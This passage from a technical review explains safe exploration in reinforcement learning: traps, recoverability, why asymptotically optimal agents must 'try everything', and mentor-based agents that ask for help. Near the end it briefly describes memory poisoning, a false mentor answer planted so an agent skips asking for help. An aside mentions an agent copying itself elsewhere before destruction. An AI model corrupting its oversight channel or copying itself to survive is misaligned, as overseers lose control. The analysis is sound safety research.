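| Recovery | Someone regularly resets the agent to the start | It loses at most one attempt, or 1 per cent of its reward over 100 attempts |
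| Recovery | The environment is communicating | Hell has an exit, so a mistake costs only the time it takes to leave |
| Recovery | Regret counts only from where the agent has ended up | An agent in Hell has no regret |
| Prior knowledge | The agent knows which actions are catastrophic | It avoids Hell from the start |
| Prior knowledge | The agent knows one safe policy, and someone resets it regularly | It can fall back on the safe policy while it learns |
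| Outside help | The agent can ask a mentor | The mentor shows it which action to take |

Even in a communicating environment, where every state is reachable from every other, mistakes can lose the agent a lot of reward. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a lower bound of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ on any learner's worst-case regret over $T$ steps in a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The diameter $D$ is the expected travel time, by the best route, between the two states that are hardest to connect, so it is infinite in a world with a trap. If the way back from a mistake takes a hundred times as long, the unavoidable regret is about ten times as large.

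Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming every mistake is reversible is more dangerous than the usual simplifying assumptions in theoretical work, many of which do little harm when they are slightly wrong. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only a little worse with another kind, but an algorithm that expects every mistake to be reversible may fail catastrophically in a world where some are not. As Plaut and colleagues put it, a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

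### How quickly the world must forgive

An agent does not need to return to the exact state it was in before a mistake. It is enough if it can regain the same level of reward. Leike and colleagues express this as recoverability. An environment $\nu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\nu}_{\nu}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big]\right|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

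Here $\pi^*_\nu$ is the best policy for $\nu$, and $V^*_\nu$ is the value of acting optimally from now on. The formula compares an agent that has acted optimally from the start with one that follows the worst policy until step $t$ and then acts optimally. The difference between their values must go to zero as $t$ grows.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends on its discount as well as on the world. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1/2 per step in a valley and would get 1 per step on a mountain, which is 20 steps away with no reward on the way. The robot can travel in both directions, so this world is communicating. With $\gamma=0.9$, going to the mountain is worth $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$ and staying in the valley is worth 1/2, so even a robot that knows the whole map stays in the valley. If a mistake takes it from the mountain to the valley, it never goes back. The world is therefore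 not recoverable under this discount, and the robot's undiscounted regret grows by 1/2 at every step.

Under the schedule $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the agent becomes more far-sighted over time. At step 100, the 20 steps without reward make up about 62 per cent of the weight of its future, so it stays in the valley. From about step 200 onwards, it leaves. The 20 steps make up less than 10 per cent of the weight by step 10,000 and about 1 per cent by step 1,000,000. Under such a schedule, every communicating world with finitely many states is recoverable.

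Leike and colleagues prove that an agent's undiscounted regret per step tends to zero if the environment is recoverable, the agent's expected shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero, and the discount is well behaved. A discount is well behaved if its weights are positive and never increase, and if the agent's horizon (how far ahead it looks) grows more slowly than its age. This theorem can't be combined with the guarantee for Inq in an ordinary communicating world, because Cohen and colleagues require Inq's horizon to stay bounded, while such a world is generally recoverable only if the horizon keeps growing.

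Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, use the long-run average reward instead of discounting. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite series of mistakes, some policy can still bring the average arbitrarily close to the best possible level again and again. They prove that, for any countable class of recoverable environments, a single policy does this in all of them.

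But the agent's average reward may also keep dropping between recoveries. Suppose a wrong action at step $k$ leaves the agent with no reward for the next $k$ steps. If the agent earns 1 at every step until it makes a mistake at step 1,000, its average falls to 1/2 by step 2,000. It can recover, but if it later tests another unfamiliar action, the average can halve again. If the agent loses reward for only $\sqrt k$ steps, a mistake at step 1,000 lowers the average to 0.97, and one at step 1,000,000 lowers it to 0.999. The agent can then keep testing unfamiliar actions forever without large drops in its average, as long as it tests them rarely enough.

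Ryabko and Hutter call the faster kind of recovery value-stability. Compare an agent that acts optimally throughout with one that has taken any $k$ actions and then learns the truth. Let $r^{\nu}_{k..k+n}$ and $r^{p\nu}_{k..k+n}$ be the rewards that the two collect from step $k$ to step $k+n$. The environment is value-stable if, after every history $z_{<k}$, the late learner has a policy $p$ with

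$$\mathbf P\Big(r^{\nu}_{k..k+n}-r^{p\nu}_{k..k+n}>d(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\ \Big|\ z_{<k}\Big)\le\varphi(n,\varepsilon),$$

where $d(k,\varepsilon)$ becomes negligible compared with $k$, and the sum of $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ over all $n$ is finite. In the example, $d$ would be $\sqrt k$. For any countable class of value-stable environments, one policy reaches the best possible long-run average in all of them. It acts on its current hypothesis about the world and from time to time tests the first hypothesis on its list that promises more. When the evidence rules one out, it moves on to the next.

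For environments where mistakes cannot be undone, Ryabko and Hutter define a more modest target, the best average reward still available after the worst possible past. In Heaven or Hell, the worst past leads to Hell, so the target is 0 and every agent reaches it.

### Optimal from inside a trap

The remaining assumption in the recovery group is a choice about what to measure. It judges an agent by what it could still achieve from its present position, however it got there. Lattimore and Hutter introduced the two standard definitions of this kind. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\nu$ of the class,

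$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds for the running average,

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Big[V^*_\nu(h_{<k})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k})\Big]\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Both terms depend on the history $h_{<t}$, which includes the agent's mistakes. If the agent chooses Hell at step 1, then from step 2 onwards the best achievable value and the agent's own value are both 0. The difference stays at zero forever, so the agent satisfies both definitions, although it falls another 1 behind an agent in Heaven at every step.

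The definitions also push agents towards traps. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure. BayesExp is a weakly optimal agent that explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

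Thompson sampling, another method of exploration, shows how this can happen. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certain, and then draws again. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one slot-machine arm always pays 0.99, exactly one of 1,000 others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayesian agent keeps pulling the safe arm and earns 10 less than the maximum, while a Thompson sampler tries arm after arm and earns about 500 less. If the wrong arms destroyed the agent instead of paying nothing, the Thompson sampler would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving its first pull. It would ignore the danger because it acts as if the arm it is about to pull were certain to be the right one.

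Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal. The 2016 proof establishes a slightly different property, that the *expected* shortfall tends to zero, and leaves weak optimality open. Neither property implies the other. An agent whose expected shortfall tends to zero can still make bad mistakes forever, provided their probability tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent can also make them forever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time.

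### An agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that the danger is not peculiar to these designs. Their theorem concerns any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and it makes one assumption about the true environment $\mu$, which they call No Heaven:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})<1\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

This condition means that the agent's prospects do not keep coming arbitrarily close to perfect. It is a mild condition. Even a world that gives a reward of 1 in nine of every ten steps satisfies it, because at $\gamma=0.9$ the value never rises above 0.94.

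The theorem also needs a definition of when an event is within the agent's reach. An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a recognisable type of situation, meaning one that a program can identify from the history, which occurs infinitely often,
- a computable plan of action,
- a fixed number of steps $k$, and
- a fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$,

such that whenever the situation occurs, following the plan for $k$ steps would make $E$ happen with a probability greater than $\varepsilon$. If no such combination exists, $E$ "becomes inaccessible". The theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

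To see why, suppose a robot passes a worn power cable every day, and each touch has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot. It touches the cable nine times and never again. Now imagine a second world that is identical until the tenth touch, after which every step gives a reward of 1 forever. If a computer could simulate the first world, it could also simulate the second, so the robot's guarantee has to cover both.

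Since the robot never touches the cable a tenth time, its experience is the same in both worlds. In the second world, a touch would be worth 1 each time the robot passes the cable. The value of what the robot actually does stays below 1 by some fixed margin, because it is the same as in the first world, where No Heaven holds. The robot therefore repeatedly falls short of the best possible value, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal in the second world. The same argument works for any other finite number of touches, so a strongly asymptotically optimal robot must touch the cable infinitely often.

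Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything Lemma. They extend it to plans of any length by induction, adding one step at a time. The chance of surviving $n$ touches is $0.99^n$, which is 37 per cent for 100 touches and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. This chance tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the robot is eventually destroyed unless touching the cable stops being dangerous or the robot stops passing it.

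The proof resembles Lattimore and Hutter's argument about long runs of "down", but it also covers policies that randomise. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, about dangers the agent meets in a positive fraction of all steps. They add that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything even where No Heaven fails.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped off something high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

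### Destroyed, incapacitated or safe

Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed", and call an agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible. In a footnote defending the word, they concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, but argue that a person or an autopilot with no way to do so has lost a great deal of ordinary freedom. Mental hospitals, for example, restrict access to pens to keep patients from harming themselves.

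This is true of some agents, but the definition also covers agents that are safe. If the robot has the cable repaired, or moves to a building without dangerous cables, its destruction may be inaccessible because it has removed or escaped the danger. An agent that had made itself indestructible would also count as incapacitated, as would one that was never in danger. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that destruction may become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" unrelated to real incapacity. "Destroyed or no longer in danger" would be an equally accurate and less alarming reading of the theorem.

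An "inaccessible" outcome can also still happen. Suppose the cable becomes safer with age, so that the $n$th touch destroys the robot with probability $1/(n+1)$. This probability eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, so on this definition the robot's destruction is inaccessible. Yet a robot that keeps touching the cable survives the first $n$ touches with probability $1/(n+1)$, which tends to zero.

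What counts as destruction is also unclear, so Cohen and colleagues leave the definition open. Two possible definitions are that all future rewards are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, but an agent in either state might already have arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine. The theorem only requires that some set of histories fits the description, such as those for which a particular person would answer "yes" when asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed.

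The theorem applies equally to harmless and desirable events. With probability 1, the robot also either wins a chess tournament or reaches a point where winning one is no longer accessible. Destruction is special because the agent can't try anything else afterwards.

The strongest assumption is that the agent must be optimal in *every* computable environment. The second world, in which the tenth touch of a cable leads to Heaven, is absurd but computable. If a designer excludes such worlds from the class, the theorem no longer applies, but the designer then has to know which worlds are safe to exclude. The theorem is therefore better evidence against asymptotic optimality as a goal than against learning agents in general. Cohen and colleagues draw a similar lesson when they ask safe exploration researchers to decide what they are trying to achieve.

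### How long an agent survives

The theorem gives no date for the agent's destruction. That depends on the risk at each step. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that an agent which is still safe enters a trap at step $t$, the probability that it is still safe after $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

An agent that faces a constant risk of 0.001 per step has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 5,000.

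If the risk $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$ shrinks over time, the agent's chance of survival depends on how fast it shrinks. With $\varepsilon_t=1/(t+1)^2$, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of surviving forever. With $\varepsilon_t=1/(t+1)$, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 0.1 per cent. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, where each exploration has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, is certain to be destroyed eventually. This certainty has no practical importance, because the agent has an 87 per cent chance of surviving the first million steps, and its chance of survival doesn't fall to one half until about step $10^{30}$.

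In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) conclude from the survival formula that robots learning without resets inevitably end up trapped unless they can avoid irreversible hazards completely. This is correct if the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, as their derivation assumes, but not if it shrinks fast enough. Resets limit the damage in either case. At a risk of 0.001 per step, a robot reset every 50 steps ends about 5 per cent of its attempts in a trap, and each reset frees it.

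Their experiments show the effect in simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm repositions objects on a table, and any object that falls off is out of reach for good. As the experimenters moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent for arms trained without resets, and stayed at zero for arms trained with them. When the experimenters added a shelf within reach below the edge, objects left the table just as often, but no run ended with an object out of reach. This shows that the arms had failed because they could not undo their mistakes, not because the task was hard.

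In a simpler task, a robot had to get past a drain whose pull was stronger than its motor. Several methods designed for learning without resets failed almost every time when the drain was largest. A method that planned with a learned model of the world also got trapped while exploring, but it eventually found a route fast enough to cross the drain and was never trapped again. An agent that can fail a few times during training may therefore learn to avoid a trap, but this is of little use if it cannot recover from its first failure.

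A team can survive losing a member. If ten robots face Heaven or Hell and one goes ahead while the others watch, at least nine of them reach Heaven. Feletti, Flocchini and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration of Arbitrary Dynamic Dangerous Networks*, study teams that explore a network containing "black holes", nodes that trap every agent that enters. Connections between nodes may disappear unpredictably, as long as a route between any two nodes always becomes available again. They prove that a large enough team can keep visiting all the safe nodes without losing every member. However, no team can correctly mark only the exits that lead to black holes, because the agents who wait can't tell whether a colleague is trapped or delayed. This strategy also requires that each trap catch only the agents that enter it, so it doesn't help if one robot's mistake burns down the building.

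### What a capable agent reveals about the risks

Since the risk per step matters so much, designers would like to know it in advance. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a possible source. They prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent's policy can extract a model of its environment from it. Their agents pursue goals that consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability of the best possible agent. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the extracted estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

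$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

Richens and colleagues suggest that such models could help people check an agent's plans for safety. But Assumption 1 restricts their theorem to environments that are finite, stationary (the probabilities don't change over time) and communicating, with at least two actions. They describe these assumptions as standard, and the restriction to communicating environments excludes every world with a trap.

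A version of Heaven or Hell shows what fails when mistakes cannot be undone. Suppose the agent chooses once between actions $a$ and $b$. In one world, $a$ leads to Heaven with probability 0.9 and $b$ with probability 0.8. In another, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. Otherwise the action leads to Hell, and the agent stays in whichever place it reaches forever.

Only the first step is uncertain. For any goal, however complex, the chance of success after choosing $a$ is therefore 0, 1, the probability that $a$ leads to Heaven, or the probability that it leads to Hell. The same is true of $b$. These numbers have the same order in both worlds, so the same policy is optimal for every goal in both. It is therefore impossible to work out from that policy whether $a$ leads to Heaven with probability 0.9 or 0.7, although the bound would require the error to shrink towards zero as $n$ grows.

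If the agent came back after each attempt, the difference between the two worlds would show in which of two goals it should choose. The first goal is that $a$ leads to Heaven in at least nine of ten attempts, and the second is that it does so in fewer. The first is the best choice in one world and the second in the other.

Even in a communicating environment, the error bound is loose for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and an agent performs perfectly on goals of depth 101, the error in the estimated probability is guaranteed only to be at most 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. The estimate could therefore be 0 or 0.005. If the event were fatal, an agent that relied on an estimate of 0 would expect to survive forever, while one that relied on 0.005 would expect a less than 1 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. To guarantee an error below 0.0005,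 the agent would have to perform perfectly on goals of depth 8,000.

### Priors that stop an agent from exploring

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI explores only if it expects to gain from it, so it doesn't have to try everything. But its caution depends on its prior, and this can turn out badly. For any computable policy $\pi$, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes the agent believe it will go to Hell if it ever departs from $\pi$.

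Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of the agent's hypotheses. Let $\nu$ be a world that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, and that pays 0 forever after any other action. The dogmatic mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, and the agent's confidence in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, it is 95 per cent sure that any other action leads to Hell. Any other action is therefore worth at most $0.05/1.05\approx0.048$, and the agent will keep following $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so.

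Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. The agent then averages 1/3 per step forever, although nothing in its world is dangerous and it would average 1/2 by tossing a coin. The policy could equally be to do nothing, or to do something reckless that happens to earn reward, so a dogmatic prior does not reliably make an agent safe. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself, by giving each environment a much more heavily weighted copy that sends the agent to Hell if it deviates from the policy.

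One can object that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that the programming language behind the prior be easy to translate to and from a reference language, but choosing the reference language raises the same problem.

An agent with a much more reasonable prior can stop exploring too. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing before some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that it never gives any reward. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the agent expects 0.59 if it tries the uncertain action once and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it explores. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 per cent confident that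 the action will never give a reward. The expected value of another attempt is then at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts to give rewards at step 150, the agent gets only half of the available reward from then on.

Leike and Hutter note that in communicating environments with observable states, a Bayesian agent whose horizon grows without limit is strongly asymptotically optimal. But in the class of all computable environments, designers have to add exploration that does not depend on the agent's own estimate of its benefits. Meulemans and colleagues mention that Thompson sampling can alleviate the effects of a bad prior. However, an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior also tests true warnings. Cohen and colleagues think their theorem makes AIXI's decision to stop exploring look reasonable, and they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

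## Asking a mentor instead of assuming a forgiving world

A mentor is a helper whom a learning agent can ask what to do instead of trying an action itself. When the lamp robot faces its two identical switches, one answer from someone who knows the switches is enough, and nobody has to assume that a new lamp will arrive in the morning. But the designer has to make assumptions about the mentor, and the mentor has to spend time answering. The usual goal of proofs about such agents is therefore to show that the agent does about as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often.

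### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed their agent, Mentee, for the same class of all computable environments in which asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee starts with one prior over environments and another over the policies its mentor might be following. At each step, it either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. It leaves all deliberate exploration to the mentor.

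It is surprisingly hard to decide when to ask. Suppose Mentee asked with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and some fact about the world was visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of questions at those steps, over an infinite lifetime, would be $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$, which is too few to learn from. Mentee instead asks with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn:

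$$\beta(h_{<t})=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\ \sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,t)}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h_{<t})\Big\}.$$

Here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps, measured by how far Mentee's beliefs about the world and the mentor would shift. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee asks, and the weights sum to at most 1, so $\beta$ is a probability. The terms with $k>0$ make Mentee likely to keep deferring until a promising period of mentoring is over.

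Cohen and colleagues prove that $\beta$ tends to zero with probability 1. Both priors have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. If $\beta$ kept returning to 5 per cent, say, Mentee would complete infinitely many periods of mentoring that each taught it some minimum amount, and the total would be infinite. They also prove that, if the agent's horizon is bounded,

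$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big]\ge 0\quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

where $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy, $\pi^h$ the mentor's, and $\mu$ the true environment. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it correctly predicts what the mentor's policy would earn and what its own will earn. If its own were worse, it would switch.

Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee still holds if Mentee has fallen into a trap, which can happen when Mentee acts on a mistaken belief and sees no reason to ask the mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe if the mentor is.

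The experiment placed Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. Other cells contained dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The test was favourable in one respect, because Mentee considered every policy that picks at random from some set of directions in each cell, and the mentor's real policy was of this kind.

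Another option is a mentor who watches the agent and vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the mentor can recognise every danger in time. But people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and they might not recognise such a sequence when an agent begins it.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a guarantee that does count traps as failures, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the first step, but it covers a much smaller class of environments. The agent has $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes a world with finitely many states and the behaviour of the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor.

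The advisor must be "$\epsilon$-sane" in every state, which means that it never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and that it takes an optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. The first condition lets the agent infer what is safe from what the advisor might do. If a hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking an action, the action does not lead into a trap under that hypothesis. The agent acts on its own only if its action passes this test under every hypothesis it still considers, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

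In world L, the left switch destroys the lamp, but the lamp robot does not know at first which world it is in. Under hypothesis L, a sane advisor might press the right switch but never the left, and under hypothesis R the reverse is true. The robot delegates because there is no switch that a sane advisor might press under both hypotheses. The advisor may leave the switches alone for a while, but at each delegation it presses the working one with probability greater than $\epsilon$. The lamp is therefore lit after fewer than $1/\epsilon$ delegations on average, and the robot then knows which world it is in.

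The rest of the algorithm resembles Thompson sampling, with the safety test added. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, and it can discard the true one. With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001, the chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most about 1 per cent. The agent might then enter a trap, so the theorem guarantees low expected regret but not safety in every run.

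As a fraction of the maximum reward, the regret is at most a constant times $\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, where $\Xi$ grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$ and $N$ is the number of hypotheses. The horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that the agent looks ahead. If we ignore the constant and every factor in $\Xi$ except $N^{3/2}$, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 takes a horizon of $10^{10}$ steps with ten hypotheses and $10^{16}$ steps with a hundred. The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon.

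Kosoy's agent can also do far better than its advisor. If every arm of a slot machine is harmless, even an advisor who pulls arms at random counts as sane. Kosoy's agent learns which arm is best, so it outperforms an agent that always delegates and never improves on random play.

### Why asking less and less can be fatal

A real agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't learn what to do state by state. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) allows infinitely many states. In its model, $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes the probabilities, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened.

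Their first result is that if an agent asks questions on an ever smaller share of its steps, catastrophe is almost certain in some environment, even though the mentor could have avoided it with certainty.

For example, suppose a robot's situation is a number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and nothing learned in one section applies to any other. The wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. If the robot works for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, it never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections. It can only guess in those, so it is wrong in about 450,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

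In the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps $T$. It must grow more slowly than $T$ because the risk can change only gradually between neighbouring situations, so a wrong action has almost no time to become dangerous in a very short section.

### Two assumptions that make self-sufficiency possible

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by combining two assumptions. The first, local generalisation, is that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one:

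$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert ,$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. If a doctor safely ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it has to be able to measure how far a new state is from earlier ones.

The robot with 10,000 sections satisfies this assumption and still fails, because its mentor could be following any of $2^{10{,}000}$ policies. So the second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. In one version of this assumption, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension $d$, so a learner who is told the right answer after each guess makes at most $d$ mistakes, whatever order the states come in. In the other version, the class has a finite VC dimension $d$,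 which is the size of the largest set of states on which its policies can produce every possible combination of two actions.

A doctor's rule of treating every spot above a certain size belongs to a class with a VC dimension of 1. The class has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing sizes in the shrinking range where the learner is still unsure. The second version therefore also requires the states to be "$\sigma$-smooth". At every step, no set of states may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution, which stops the adversary from concentrating on ever smaller ranges.

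A learnable class is not enough without local generalisation. If nearby states can differ completely in risk, a single wrong guess can be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that catastrophe then can't be avoided in general.

### Three reductions

The first paper deals only with avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2026) extends the result to reward. Plaut and colleagues turn an ordinary learner, in three steps, into an agent that earns nearly as much reward as its mentor in a world with traps.

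The ordinary learner predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer after every step. The new learner asks the mentor at about $k$ random steps out of $T$ and learns only from those answers. If the ordinary learner makes at most $d$ mistakes, the new one makes at most $dT/k$ on average.

*Limiting the damage of each mistake.* Before it acts, the agent checks whether the mentor, when asked in a state at most $\varepsilon$ away, gave the action that the learner now proposes. If not, the agent asks the mentor and follows the answer. If so, local generalisation limits the extra risk of the proposed action to $L\varepsilon$, even if the action is wrong. The total extra risk is then at most $L\varepsilon dT/k$. But the agent may have to ask in every region of its world, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^n$ questions in $n$ dimensions.

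The last step, from survival to reward, uses the same algorithm. Since the agent never observes the risks, its behaviour can't depend on them, and the bound holds for every risk function at once. Plaut and colleagues choose risk functions built from the world's transition probabilities. The bound then limits how far the states the agent visits can drift from those the mentor would have visited. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the regret is at most $T+1$ times the total extra risk. Regret compares the agent and the mentor on separate runs from the same start, so an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of $T-1$.

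With $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$, the final theorem is

$$\text{Regret}=O\!\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\,(d\log T+\sigma^{+})\Big),\qquad \text{Questions}=O\!\Big(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\,\big(d+\sigma^{+}+\mathbb{E}[D^n]\big)\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits, and $\sigma^+$ is $1/\sigma$ for smooth states and 0 in the Littlestone version. Local generalisation has to hold for the transition probabilities but need not hold for the rewards. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for worlds with traps and infinitely many states.

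### What the exponent means

The average regret per step shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is $T^{-1/4}$ in one dimension. The share of steps in which the agent asks shrinks at the same rate. Over 10,000 steps in one dimension, with $d=L=1$, the agent asks about 1,000 questions and uses a radius of 0.01. It makes about ten mistakes, each with an extra risk of 0.01, for a total of 0.1. It therefore loses at most about a tenth of the available reward.

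| Dimensions | Average regret shrinks as | Steps until it is 0.1 | Questions by then | Steps until it is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{-1/4}$ | $10^{4}$ | $10^{3}$ | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | $T^{-1/6}$ | $10^{6}$ | $10^{5}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | $T^{-1/12}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | $T^{-1/22}$ | $10^{22}$ | $10^{21}$ | $10^{44}$ |

In five dimensions, a mentor who answered one question per second would be busy for about 3,000 years. In the smooth version with $d=L=\sigma=1$, one of the factors that the table ignores, $d\log T+\sigma^+$, alone raises the first figure from 10,000 steps to more than two billion.

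Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, even though it covers infinite worlds in which every error is recoverable, so irreversible mistakes don't explain these numbers. In both results, the agent has to learn about every region of a space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest giving the agent a set of examples beforehand, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. The numbers are upper bounds, so a real agent might need far fewer steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

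### An adversary is not a hostile environment

Proofs in this field often let an "adversary" choose what happens to the agent, so they seem to cover hostile environments. In the second reduction, the adversary chooses the mentor's policy at the start and then picks each new state based on everything that has happened so far. It has less freedom in the final theorem, where it must fix in advance the rule by which states follow from actions.

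But in either case, the environment can't interfere with how the agent gets help. The theorem assumes that the mentor answers every question truthfully before the agent has to act, and that the agent's record of past states and answers stays intact. It therefore doesn't cover a weasel that chews through the line to the mentor, or an intruder who adds a false entry to the agent's memory, such as an answer the mentor never gave. With that false entry, the agent would treat a dangerous state as familiar and wouldn't ask for help. Corrupted distance measurements would do the same damage without an intruder. Plaut and colleagues compare assuming accurate measurements to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

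Some hostile environments satisfy the assumptions, but the theorem guarantees little in them. If the power fails permanently no matter what anyone does, the mentor would have lost as much as the agent, so the agent has no regret.

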